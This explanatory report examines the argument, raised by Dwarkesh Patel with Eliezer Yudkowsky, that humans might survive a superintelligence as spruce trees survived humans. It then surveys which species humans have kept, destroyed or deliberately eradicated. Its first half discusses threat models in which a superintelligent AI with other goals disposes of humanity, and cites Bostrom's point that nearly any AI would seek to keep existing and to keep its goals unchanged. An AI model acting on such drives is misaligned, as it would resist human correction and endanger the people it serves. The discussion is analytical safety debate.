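# Would a world with superintelligence keep spruce trees? Living nature, the things people want kept, and the argument from humans as the only known general intelligence

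## What is the question, and where does it come from?

If people build an AI far more capable than themselves, it may gain the power to decide what becomes of life on Earth, including human life. Writers on AI safety disagree about what it would do with that power. One hopeful argument is that humans might survive such an AI much as other species have survived humans. Humans are the only species with general intelligence and have had it for hundreds of thousands of years, and a great many other species still live alongside them. Perhaps another general intelligence would behave similarly.

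The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky in an interview that Patel published on 6 April 2023. Yudkowsky has worked on the dangers of AI since 2001, and he had just called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further AI training runs. He expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and Patel spent much of the four-hour interview looking for reasons to doubt this.

### The exchange

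About three hours in, one of the reasons Patel still had was that an AI that learns from human writing might end up sympathetic to human motives. He put the chance of that at 10 per cent or more. Yudkowsky asked him to name one goal that an AI could pursue to the limit and still leave humanity flourishing. Patel suggested that the AI might want to keep humans the way humans keep animals in a zoo. Yudkowsky said that a zoo did not sound like flourishing. Patel withdrew the word, and Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with the zoo as a prediction, other than that Patel didn't like it.

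Patel changed the example to spruce trees. Someone watching the start of human evolution, he said, could have asked how likely it was that this new intelligence would flourish in a way compatible with their survival. Yudkowsky replied that humans are not compatible with spruce trees in the long term, though if things go well people might make a space for them, so long as the "Mitochondrial Liberation Front" does not object. The Front is a movement Yudkowsky made up, which regards mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, as slaves of the larger organism.

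Patel called this a weird hypothetical and returned to the historical record, in which general intelligence has existed on Earth all that time and the spruces are still here. Yudkowsky agreed, but only "as a very special case", since some humans may conclude that they specifically want spruce trees to keep existing. He compared Patel's reasoning to firing an arrow and drawing the target afterwards. He also doubted that people would want to conserve all of nature, and suggested they might get rid of venomous bites, for example.

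Patel objected that Yudkowsky was answering a question about the future by assuming a disputed version of it. Yudkowsky replied that the past is not evidence either way, because humans have not yet had the options that would test them. Patel still maintained that there would be spruce trees millions of years from now, even if people became much smarter by augmenting their brains. He said this matters because humans are the only evidence anyone has of general intelligence arising. In this comparison, people would have the same relation to the AI they create as spruce trees have to people.

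Yudkowsky then asked what exactly would survive. He wanted to know whether Patel meant ordinary spruce trees or giant sparkling ones with built-in rockets, and whether the trees' diseases would be preserved too. He argued that an AI that had its own reason to preserve old forms of life might keep humans as pets who still die of cancer and old age, or that bacteria might serve its purpose just as well. Patel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point and moved on to a thought experiment about dogs that people breed to be both clever and friendly.

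Patel's concession was narrow, and a few minutes later he said he still did not put the chance of doom above 50 per cent. He also kept to the rule behind the spruce example, that people who disagree about the future and have nothing better to go on should start from what the world looks like now. He had already used that rule near the start of the interview, when the two men argued over how far humans have drifted from what natural selection favoured.

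### The argument in steps

Patel was talking, not writing a paper, and he never laid the argument out in full. In its strongest form it goes something like this:

1. Humans are a general intelligence, and the only one whose treatment of other living things anyone has been able to observe.
2. At the start of human evolution, an observer who knew only that a general intelligence was on its way would have had as much reason to fear for spruce trees as people now have to fear for themselves.
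3. Humans have had general intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years, and spruce trees still flourish.
4. Humans would go on keeping spruce trees even if they had far greater powers.
5. A superintelligence would be enough like humans, in whatever makes them leave other living things standing, for human conduct to be some guide to its own.
6. What spruce trees have had from humans is close enough to what people want for themselves.

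The argument's conclusion is that, unless other evidence outweighs the evidence from humans, people should give a fair probability to a superintelligence leaving them alive and well, and should not assume that nearly every goal it might have would lead to their extinction.

This is far from a guarantee that humans will be fine, but it contradicts Yudkowsky, who holds that a goal picked at random for an AI would almost certainly be incompatible with humans existing.

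Yudkowsky did not dispute that humans are the only case (premise 1), and he granted that spruce trees are still here (premise 3), though neither man mentioned the species that humans have wiped out. His remark about the long term and his later point about options both go against premise 4. So does the joke about the Mitochondrial Liberation Front, because people who cared more about other living things than most people do today might refuse, for that reason, to leave them as they are.

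Patel chose spruce trees in 2023 from among the things he could already see had survived, which counts against premise 2. No observer at the dawn of humanity would have picked them. Patel also belongs to the species whose tastes helped decide what survived. A fairer test would list the species first and then check what happened to them.

When Yudkowsky called the spruces a special case, he was also attacking premise 5. On his account, the trees' prospects depend on humans liking them, and another mind need not. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) quotes an older example Yudkowsky gave of people assuming that other minds share their tastes. Covers of pulp science fiction magazines used to show monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find a woman attractive because the artist did. The charm of a spruce forest may likewise depend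 on human taste.

The complaint about the zoo is an objection to premise 6, and the questions about diseases, rockets and pets are objections to both premises 5 and 6. An AI could have a reason to keep humans in existence that gave it no reason to keep them as they would want to be.

Patel gave premise 5 the least support in this part of the conversation. Hours earlier, he had argued that models built from human text would start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky had answered that a system that learns to predict every kind of person is closer to an actor than to any of the characters it plays. Neither had persuaded the other by the time the spruce trees came up.

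### Terms

General intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including new ones, as humans do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether that ability is good for the species that has it, calls it a "meta-capability", a capacity that makes it easier to acquire other capacities. The paper's example is the range of places where humans live. Humans evolved on the African savannah and later settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and ocean islands, developing clothing, shelter, farming and navigation as they went. Each of those skills also gave people a new way to affect forests.

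*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) supports Patel's first premise. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. Its tests come from human psychology because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". That claim holds only while no AI meets the definition.

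Some researchers doubt that humans meet it either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, arguing that human cognition is "not general in any meaningful way". It also cites François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and who calls human cognition general only in a limited sense. This objection doesn't undermine Patel's premise 1, which requires only that human abilities were broad enough to give people power over other species, whatever we call that breadth. It does weaken premise 5, because two minds that are each broad within limits may have different limits, which would make the conduct of one weaker evidence about the other.

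In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in almost every field, and he counted social skills, creativity in science and "general wisdom" among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are much worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. He left open whether a superintelligence would be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

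Bostrom did not restrict what a superintelligence is made of, so humans who enhanced their own brains far enough would also count. Anyone who takes "general wisdom" to include knowing what deserves protection has answered the question about spruce trees by definition. This report therefore uses the narrower sense of intelligence from Bostrom's 2012 paper: skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Having that skill implies nothing about what the planner wants.

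In the same paper, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He thought the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, because an agent might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

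The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Patel told Yudkowsky that he accepted it, but goals wildly unlike human ones seemed less likely to him than to Yudkowsky, given how evolution turned out and how developers train AI. Pointing out that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible therefore does not answer his claim.

Alignment is roughly the work of making AI do what people intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers define it in many ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. In practice researchers work on behaviour, because they still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have.

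"What people intend" can mean several things, and an AI could leave very different numbers of trees standing depending on which one it follows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats Iason Gabriel's 2020 distinction between five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A landowner might tell an AI to get as much timber as it can from a hillside of spruce. If the AI follows the instruction, it fells every tree. If it follows the intention behind the instruction, it probably spares the row that shelters the owner's house. The owner might also prefer to give up some income for the view, and has an interest in keeping the roots that help prevent a landslide. An AI that followed human values would also consider what the forest is worth to people who do not own it.

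The biosphere is all living things on Earth and the conditions that sustain them. Human-preferred features are the parts of the present world that people want kept in the form they like, such as forests, landscapes and free human lives. A fungus that rots spruce trees is part of the biosphere, but few people would list it among the features they want kept.

### Three questions in one

Patel and Yudkowsky were discussing three questions and did not always say which.

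Patel and Yudkowsky were both answering what humans would do with far greater powers. Patel predicted that spruce trees would still exist millions of years from now, and Yudkowsky said that people might make a space for them.

An AI that followed human wishes would give people whatever they chose, so its actions would depend partly on what people would want if they had more power. They would also depend on which of Gabriel's five targets the AI followed, and on whose wishes counted. The common definition of alignment refers to an AI's creators or operators, who may be a small group with unusual opinions about forests.

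What would an AI with other goals do? Almost all of Yudkowsky's warnings are about this case, the one in which humans would be in the same position as the spruces.

Someone could consistently believe that powerful humans would keep spruce trees, that an obedient AI would keep them on people's behalf, and that an AI with other goals would clear away both the trees and the people. Patel went from a prediction about augmented humans to a hope about "the intelligence we create" within a few sentences, and only premise 5 connects the prediction to the hope.

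Bostrom described three ways of predicting what a superintelligence would want and do, and they match these questions fairly well. The first applies to a digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail. Such a mind might inherit the original's motives, which would make the human record a reasonable guide, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. The second applies if designers succeed in giving an AI the goal they intended. An observer could then predict that the AI would pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent AI would pursue it more resourcefully. The third works even for an observer who knows almost nothing about an AI's final goals, because some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and keeping one's goals from being altered. Yudkowsky made a similar point earlier in the interview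 when he said that an agent that wants anything will get more of it if it has more power.

A system that learns from human text does not fit neatly under any of the three. Nobody copied it from a brain, and its developers cannot yet specify its goals precisely, but it has learned from an enormous amount of writing about the things people care for, including forests. Patel thought this should make some difference, while Yudkowsky thought it made very little.

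### What counts as keeping

The word "keep" causes trouble of its own. It can mean at least four things, and each has a counterpart for human beings.

| Sense of "keeping" | For spruce trees | For humans |
|---|---|---|
| The species survives somewhere | Seeds in a freezer, or a few trees in a botanical garden | A small population in something like a zoo |
| The ecosystem goes on working | A forest that regrows, holds its soil and feeds its birds and insects, with or without foresters | A society that feeds itself and raises children, whoever is in charge |
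| It stays wild | A forest that nobody steers, where fire, beetles and fungi take their course | People who run their own affairs and have no keeper |
| It stays in the form people like | Healthy green woods of the kind people go walking in | Lives of the kind people would choose |

Any one of these can exist without the others. A timber plantation may hold more spruces than the forest it replaced but support far fewer other species. Bark beetles can kill most of the trees in a wild forest and destroy the look that visitors came for. A forester who fights the beetles preserves that look but makes the forest less wild. That is why Yudkowsky's question about diseases was a good one. Spruce trees in a wild forest have diseases, but people who imagine saving the forest mostly picture healthy trees.

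The same conflict arises for people. If an AI preserved humans in their ancestral state and never interfered, they would still get cancer and die of old age. If it cured disease and aging and arranged their lives for the best, they would no longer run their own lives. Most people would like the cures without giving up that control, but an AI would have little reason to provide this unless it cared about what people want.

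Patel's zoo counts as keeping only in the weakest sense, that the species survives somewhere. Spruce trees still growing in 2023 are good evidence of that kind of keeping, and in many places of working forests too. But Patel had asked for a future in which humans "survive and flourish", which would also require what the last two rows of the table describe.

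## Which living things have humans kept, and which have they destroyed?

Patel's example is accurate. Botanists recognise about 37 species of spruce, which grow across the cooler parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the best-known ones are in no danger. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, places Norway spruce and Engelmann spruce in its safest category, "least concern". But a fair test of how humans treat living things must also include the rarer spruces, other trees, wild animals, and the germs and parasites that people have tried to eradicate.

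### Spruces

Foresters have planted Norway spruce across Europe, far beyond its natural range. It grows fast and straight, and mills can turn it into building timber or paper pulp. British foresters chose Sitka spruce, from the Pacific coast of North America, because it does well on wet, poor ground, and it now makes up about half of Britain's conifer woodland. Engelmann spruce has a smaller market among guitar makers, who prize the sound of its wood.

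Some other spruces are at risk. Koyama's spruce survives only in small stands in the mountains of central Japan, on less than 100 square kilometres in all, and IUCN lists it as critically endangered. When a typhoon knocks down one of the trees, a faster-growing species usually takes its place. The Taiwan spruce is one of Taiwan's most important timber trees, and people have cut so much of it that IUCN lists it as vulnerable. Loggers have also reduced the Lijiang spruce of China and Bhutan by 30 per cent in 75 years. They cut down wild stands of these last two species because the timber is good, which is also why foresters have planted millions of Norway spruces.

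At least one spruce species has died out since about the time humans reached the Americas. In the 1930s a botanist found fossil cones from near the end of the last ice age in the Tunica Hills of Louisiana. He took them for white spruce, which now grows far to the north, but they were twice as long as white spruce cones. Jackson and Weng (1999), in *Late Quaternary extinction of a tree species in eastern North America*, identified them as a separate species. They named it *Picea critchfieldii* after the botanist Bill Critchfield, who had doubted that the cones were white spruce. According to the United States Geological Survey, it is the only tree species known to have gone extinct at the end of that ice age.

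Nobody knows what killed it. Undark's *The Enduring Mystery of Critchfield's Spruce* describes several possible causes. The climate warmed quickly from about 20,000 years ago, cooled suddenly about 13,000 years ago and warmed again a thousand years later. The places that suited the tree may have vanished in one of those swings, or they may have moved faster than the tree could spread. A competitor, an insect or a fungus could have killed the last trees, and people spreading across the continent could have brought the pest with them. The palaeontologist Paul Martin suspected fires that people lit. Jackson wanted to do fieldwork that might have identified the cause, but he could not get funding and gave up.

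So the lost spruce is weak evidence against humans and better evidence that the record of plant extinctions has gaps. Scientists who study fossil pollen and needles often can't tell which species of spruce they are looking at, so they can easily miss the extinction of one species when its relatives survive. According to Undark, Jackson does not know whether he found the only major tree that died out or the first of many.

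### Other trees

In *Mapping tree density at a global scale*, Thomas Crowther and colleagues (2015) estimated that there were about three trillion trees, or some 400 for each person then alive. They took counts from more than 400,000 forest plots, worked out how tree density varies with climate, soil and land use, and used satellite data to estimate density where there were no plots. They also estimated that people were cutting down about 15 billion trees a year and that the total had fallen by about 46 per cent since the start of civilisation. The 46 per cent figure is the least certain, because it depends on reconstructing where forests stood thousands of years ago.

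Even with three trillion trees in the world, many tree species could be close to extinction. The Global Tree Assessment, a project of more than 1,000 specialists, looked at each species separately. IUCN's *More than one in three tree species worldwide faces extinction* (2024) reported that at least 16,425 of the 47,282 species assessed were at risk. That is 35 per cent, and the headline figure of 38 per cent presumably leaves out species about which too little is known. More than twice as many tree species were threatened as bird, mammal, reptile and amphibian species combined. In South America, which has the most tree species, the largest threat was farmers and ranchers clearing forest. Worldwide, trees on islands were in the worst position, since a species that lives on one island has nowhere else to grow when people build on its land or bring in a new pest. By December 2026 the Red List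 covered more than 50,000 tree species, according to *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026), a notice from BGCI, the botanic gardens' network that helped lead the assessment.

A tree species can also stay off the threatened list while its old forests disappear. Eastern white pine once dominated forests around the Great Lakes. Settlers cleared much of it for farms and then took the tallest, straightest trees for ships. The species survives over a wide range, but little remains of the ancient forest, which many people would have wanted to keep. *Genetic Diversity, Structure and Effective Population Size of Old-Growth vs. Second-Growth Populations* cites a 1993 estimate that Canada's untouched white pine forest had shrunk to about 0.5 per cent of the area white pine forest covered before European settlement.

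Carelessness killed more American chestnuts than logging did. A foreign fungus appeared in New York in 1904 and killed about four billion of the trees within a generation, according to *Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience*. In parts of the Appalachians, one tree in four had been a chestnut. People valued the tree for its nuts and timber, and nobody set out to harm it. The trade in living plants had carried the fungus across an ocean to trees with no previous exposure to it.

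Humans did not cause every loss of trees. *Cenozoic losses of tree diversity constrain climatic adaptation*, a survey of fossils from Western and Central Europe, found that most of the tree genera lost from the region had disappeared by about 2.6 million years ago, when the ice ages began. Another 27, including redwood and swamp cypress, disappeared during the ice ages, most of them long before anyone felled forests. The survey found that only olive, wingnut and lilac were lost from the region in the most recent period, which began hundreds of thousands of years ago, and all three still grow elsewhere.

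### Animals

Large animals fared much worse than trees when humans spread around the world. Jackson and Weng note that many mammals died out in North America and Europe as the last ice age ended, and that some scientists blame the changing environment and others human hunters. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Christopher Sandom and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by mapping 177 species of large mammal that vanished between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago and comparing each region's losses with its changes in climate and its history of human settlement. The losses were more closely linked to human settlement than to climate. Australia and the Americas, where large animals had never met humans before, lost most of theirs, while sub-Saharan Africa, where animals and humans had evolved side by side, lost few.

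Extinctions on islands are easier to attribute to people, because people often arrived when the climate was fairly steady. New Zealand had nine species of moa, flightless birds of which the largest stood taller than a person. Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century, and within roughly 200 years they had wiped out the moa for food, using fire, snares and hand weapons. Patel's third premise, that spruces still flourish, would be false if it were about moa or mammoths.

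Humans have since replaced wild mammals with a small number of tame ones. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the combined weight of each group:

| Group | Combined weight, millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | about 630 |
| Humans | about 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | about 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | about 20 |

Livestock outweigh wild land mammals by about thirty to one, and pet and stray dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The estimates for wild species are rough because nobody has counted the animals in most of them, so the team worked from range maps and the habits of better-known relatives. Even a large error would leave the proportions much the same. An earlier study, *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018), estimated that the weight of wild mammals had fallen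 to about a sixth of its level before humans spread, while the weight of all mammals had risen fourfold.

Most of that rise is cattle. People have kept them in enormous numbers, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627.

For species alive today, the fullest count is the Red List. Its December 2026 edition covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633, or 28 per cent, are threatened, according to Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*. In 2019, the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* gave 28,338 out of 105,732, or 27 per cent. The number of threatened species has grown mainly because specialists have assessed more species, so the two totals reveal very little about whether extinction risk is rising. The risk varies a great deal between groups. *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*,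 from the Ukrainian outlet TSN, gives 71 per cent for cycads, an ancient group of palm-like plants, 41 per cent for amphibians, 30 per cent for conifers, 26 per cent for mammals and 11 per cent for birds.

Bird trends are easier to follow because people have watched birds closely for a long time. Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker* reports that 61 per cent of the 1,360 bird species specialists reassessed in 2025 had declining populations, up from 44 per cent in 2016.

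Far fewer species have gone extinct. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja* (2026) counted 951 extinct species among the 175,909 assessed in the July 2026 edition, including 83 that are extinct only in the wild. That is about half of one per cent, the best figure in this record for Patel's side. The figure is a minimum, because scientists still describe about 16,000 new species a year, and a species that vanished before anyone described it cannot appear on the list.

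The much larger figure of one million species at risk comes from a 2019 report by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. Its experts took the share of threatened species in well-studied groups, about a quarter, assumed a lower share of a tenth for insects, and applied both to an estimate of the number of animal and plant species on Earth, most of them unnamed. The World Economic Forum contrasts that kind of approximation with IUCN's species-by-species assessments. The two figures are compatible, but the reliability of the million depends on the guess about insects.

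Neither figure covers most microscopic life. The Red List's rules exclude micro-organisms, which include many fungi and single-celled organisms, according to Our World in Data's *Number of species evaluated for their level of extinction risk* (2026). So for much of the biosphere, nobody knows what humans have kept.

### Did protection grow with wealth and technology?

Patel expected spruces to survive even if people became much more capable. It therefore matters whether people have treated other species better as they became richer and better equipped, and in some ways they have.

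Whalers killed most of the world's sei whales in the twentieth century, when better ships and equipment made it practical to hunt far offshore. Governments began to protect the species in the North Pacific in 1975. Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports that the number of adults has grown from roughly 15,000 in the mid-1970s to 45,000 now. The population may still be 50 to 70 per cent smaller than in 1956.

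The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, had disappeared from the wild by 1972 after decades of hunting. With money and patience, breeders kept it alive in captivity and released it, and more than 1,200 adults now live wild. According to Arab News' *Arabian oryx upgraded to near-threatened status after decades of Saudi conservation*, Saudi managers use genetic records to pair animals and to decide which ones to move between herds, and the country fines hunters 90,000 riyals for each oryx they kill. Poorer societies with no genetics laboratories could not have brought the animal back in this way, though they would also have lacked the motor vehicles that hunters used.

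The numbat, a small striped marsupial from Western Australia, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to ABC Color. People had introduced foxes and cats, which were eating the numbats. Conservationists controlled these predators and bred numbats in captivity. The species still occupies only 0.04 per cent of its historical range.

Forests have come back in many rich countries. As people leave poor farmland for cities and farmers grow more food on good land, trees return to the abandoned fields or foresters plant them there. Europe's forest area grew by about 9 per cent between 1990 and 2020, and woodland now covers about 13 per cent of the United Kingdom, up from about 5 per cent in 1900. The *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, found that deforestation worldwide had slowed from 17.6 million hectares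 a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million in the decade to 2025. Growth and planting made up for more than half of the recent loss, leaving a net loss of about 4 million hectares a year.

The area under formal protection has grown too. Yellowstone, often called the first national park, dates only from 1872. The *Protected Planet Report 2024* found that 17.6 per cent of the land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the sea were protected, and governments have agreed to aim for 30 per cent of each by 2030.

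There are good reasons to discount some of this. Much of Britain's new woodland is Sitka spruce in even-aged plantations, which shelter fewer native species than the old woods did. Protected areas may also contain farms, roads and towns, as *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (Kendall Jones and colleagues, 2018) found by comparing their boundaries with a map of human activity. Park boundaries also don't stop viruses. African swine fever has spread across the main islands of Indonesia, and Down To Earth reports that the Sulawesi babirusa, a wild pig with tusks that curl upwards, has disappeared from places including a national park.

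Rich countries also get part of their food, timber and rubber from forests elsewhere. In *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove (2025) traced the imports of 24 high-income countries to the forests cleared to produce them between 2001 and 2015, then compared the cleared areas with the ranges of forest-dependent birds, mammals and reptiles. Those countries' consumption accounted for about 13 per cent of the range that such species lost worldwide. On average, each country did about 15 times as much damage abroad as at home. A country can therefore regain its own woods and pay for better parks while its consumers fund deforestation abroad. It is hard to say how much of Europe's recovery depends on such imports, because European farmers also grow far more per hectare than they used to.

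The declines inside rich countries have no such explanation. Europe has 483 threatened species of freshwater mollusc, more than any other region. North America comes second with 431 and has the most recorded extinctions, 79. Rich countries survey their rivers better, which accounts for some of these high counts. But Infobae's *Los moluscos de agua dulce en peligro* (2026) lists causes that wealth and engineering have not eliminated: pollution, heavy extraction of water for farming, droughts worsened by climate change, and invasive species such as the zebra mussel.

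Hedgehogs have declined in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia, all rich places where people are fond of hedgehogs. IUCN estimates that national populations fell by 16 to 33 per cent over ten years, and points to intensive farming, roads and building. A British campaign, Hedgehog Street, tries to help.

New machines also let people reach species that no one could have threatened a century ago. Snails, limpets and mussels live around hot vents on the ocean floor, at depths of up to 5,000 metres, and scientists discovered many of them only about ten years ago. According to ABC Color, 125 of the 201 such species assessed are at risk from deep-sea mining, because the machines raise clouds of sediment that smother them.

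The figures suggest that as people grew richer and better equipped, they became more willing to rescue particular species but also more able to damage the rest. In 2021 leaders of countries with more than 85 per cent of the world's forests pledged to end deforestation by 2030, but forests were still being permanently lost in 2023. CBS News' *More than a third of all trees species at risk of extinction* cites an assessment that put that year's permanent losses at 6.37 million hectares, though it counts differently from the UN agency.

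### Organisms that people want to be rid of

Conservation lists contain the species people would miss. For some others, extinction is the goal, and there the record is one of partial success.

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in other animals, and a vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

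The smallpox virus still exists in two high-security laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. In 1996 the WHO's governing assembly resolved that both should destroy their stocks by June 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed the date. Those who want the stocks destroyed mainly fear an accident or a theft. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, Janet Parker, caught smallpox in a building where scientists were studying it, and died. Others want to keep the virus because they say researchers need it to test drugs and vaccines, in case a government has a secret stock or somebody rebuilds the virus from its published genome.

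This last worry became more concrete when the Canadian virologist David Evans and his team assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. They reported the work in 2018, and it can support either camp. If anyone competent could rebuild smallpox, the world may need the existing samples to prepare its defences, but a laboratory could also make new samples if it ever needed them. Hardly anyone in the dispute argues that the virus should go on existing for its own sake.

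Rinderpest, or cattle plague, was a relative of measles that killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s and caused famine. Vets eradicated it with a vaccine, and international bodies announced its end in 2011. In 2019 the Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections of the virus, recorded the genetic sequences of its samples and then destroyed the samples. A few approved laboratories elsewhere still hold samples.

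There is no vaccine or drug against guinea worm. People swallow its larvae in drinking water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, usually on the leg. Villagers have almost ended the disease by filtering their water and keeping infected people out of ponds. There were about 3.5 million cases in 1986 and ten in 2025, according to a provisional count from the Carter Center, which leads the campaign. But the worm has found other hosts, and infected dogs in Chad now far outnumber infected people, so workers pay owners to report their dogs and tie them up. If the campaign succeeds, the worm will probably be extinct, which is the campaigners' aim.

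The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. From the 1950s onwards, American scientists bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them by the million. A female screwworm normally mates only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring. Over about fifty years, the United States and its neighbours used this method to push the fly south as far as Panama, but South America never got rid of it. The fly was spreading again in Panama by 2023 and reached Mexico in November 2024, so ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025) was already out of date when it said that the fly had gone from North and Central America.

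Genetic engineering might make it possible to wipe out a species completely. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (2025), published in *Science*, Gregory Kaebnick, James Collins and colleagues asked whether people should ever do this on purpose. The paper came out of a workshop of 19 experts in Arizona in May 2024, according to CSIRO's *The ethics of deliberate extinction explored in Science*. Collins had originally wondered whether using such technology to cause full extinction should be ruled out entirely, according to ASU News. Kaebnick, the lead author, described the group's answer as "almost, but not quite".

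The case against the screwworm seemed strongest to the group because the fly causes a great deal of suffering and other species do not appear to depend on it. Kaebnick said that most of the group were moved by the suffering of domestic animals, for which people are responsible, although he found it very hard to say how much suffering would be enough to justify eradication. Institut Pasteur de Montevideo's *Eradicating One Species to Help Others* (2025) points out that wild animals also suffer from the fly. The group also wanted the people who live where the fly does to be involved in any decision and to have a real chance to argue against the plan.

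Mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* group transmit malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, far more than the screwworm does. Yet the authors were less willing to support eradicating the mosquito, because a parasite it carries causes the disease. If scientists could attack the parasite directly, they would not need to eliminate the mosquito. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species*, by four of the authors, nevertheless names both the mosquito and the screwworm as plausible candidates for extinction.

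People propose to use a gene drive against the mosquito. An ordinary gene has a 50 per cent chance of passing from a parent to each offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) built one that disrupts a gene called *doublesex* and makes females sterile when they inherit two copies. They released it among caged mosquitoes, and the populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations. The result may not carry over to Africa, where populations are scattered and resistance might evolve. Politics has also been an obstacle. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, the best-known research group in the field. As an early step, the group had been releasing modified mosquitoes there that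 did not carry a gene drive.

The group's remaining case was rats and mice, which have destroyed seabird colonies on many islands. A gene drive might remove them from an island without poison, but the group thought that even a small risk of the drive escaping and eliminating the species worldwide would be too high. This restraint is surprising, because few animals have done people more harm than rats, but it comes from ethicists and conservation biologists rather than from people who live with rats.

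### Parasites with defenders

Parasites make up a large part of animal life, but until recently conservationists rarely considered them. When keepers brought the last wild California condors into captivity in the 1980s to save the species, they treated the birds for lice, and a louse known only from condors seems to have died out as a result.

Colin Carlson and colleagues (2020), in *A global parasite conservation plan*, proposed that biologists find and describe parasites, assess their risk of extinction and include them in plans to protect their hosts. Their case is partly practical, since parasites hold down the numbers of their hosts and move energy through food webs, and an ecosystem without them may behave unexpectedly. The plan leaves out the guinea worm and other parasites of humans and domestic animals, which Carlson and colleagues think people should go on controlling. IUCN lists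 one louse as critically endangered. It lives on the pygmy hog, a rare animal from the foothills of the Himalayas.

Foresters fight spruce pests much as vets fight cattle diseases. The European spruce bark beetle bores into weakened trees and breeds under the bark, and in large enough numbers it can overwhelm healthy trees too. Foresters look for fresh boring dust, fell the infested trees, and take them away or strip the bark before the young beetles fly. After the drought of 2018, they could not remove infested trees fast enough. Germany lost about half a million hectares of forest in a little over three years, most of it spruce, and much of it on warm, low ground where spruce grew only because people had planted it.

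They make similar efforts against root rot, a fungal disease that gets in through freshly cut stumps and spreads from root to root. Forest workers coat the stumps with urea or with the spores of a harmless fungus that takes over the wood first. Foresters want to keep the losses below what the treatment costs, and nobody expects to make either the beetle or the rot extinct.

After storms in 1983, managers of the Bavarian Forest National Park left the fallen spruces where they lay. Bark beetles bred in them and then killed the old trees over thousands of hectares. Many local people were horrified at the grey hillsides. Young spruces grew up among the dead trunks, and rare fungi and beetles that live on dead wood returned. The managers still fight bark beetles along the edge of the park, because the owners of neighbouring forests want to sell their timber.

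### What decided the outcome

People have kept some useful species and destroyed others, depending on who gained from their use. A farmer who breeds cattle owns the calves, and a forester who plants Norway spruce can expect to sell the trees or leave them to someone who will. Whalers had no such reason to spare a sei whale, since another ship might take it the next day. Aurochs and wild stands of Taiwan spruce were likewise valuable to whoever took them first. Freshwater mussels are useful because they filter river water, but everyone downstream benefits and nobody pays to keep the mussels alive.

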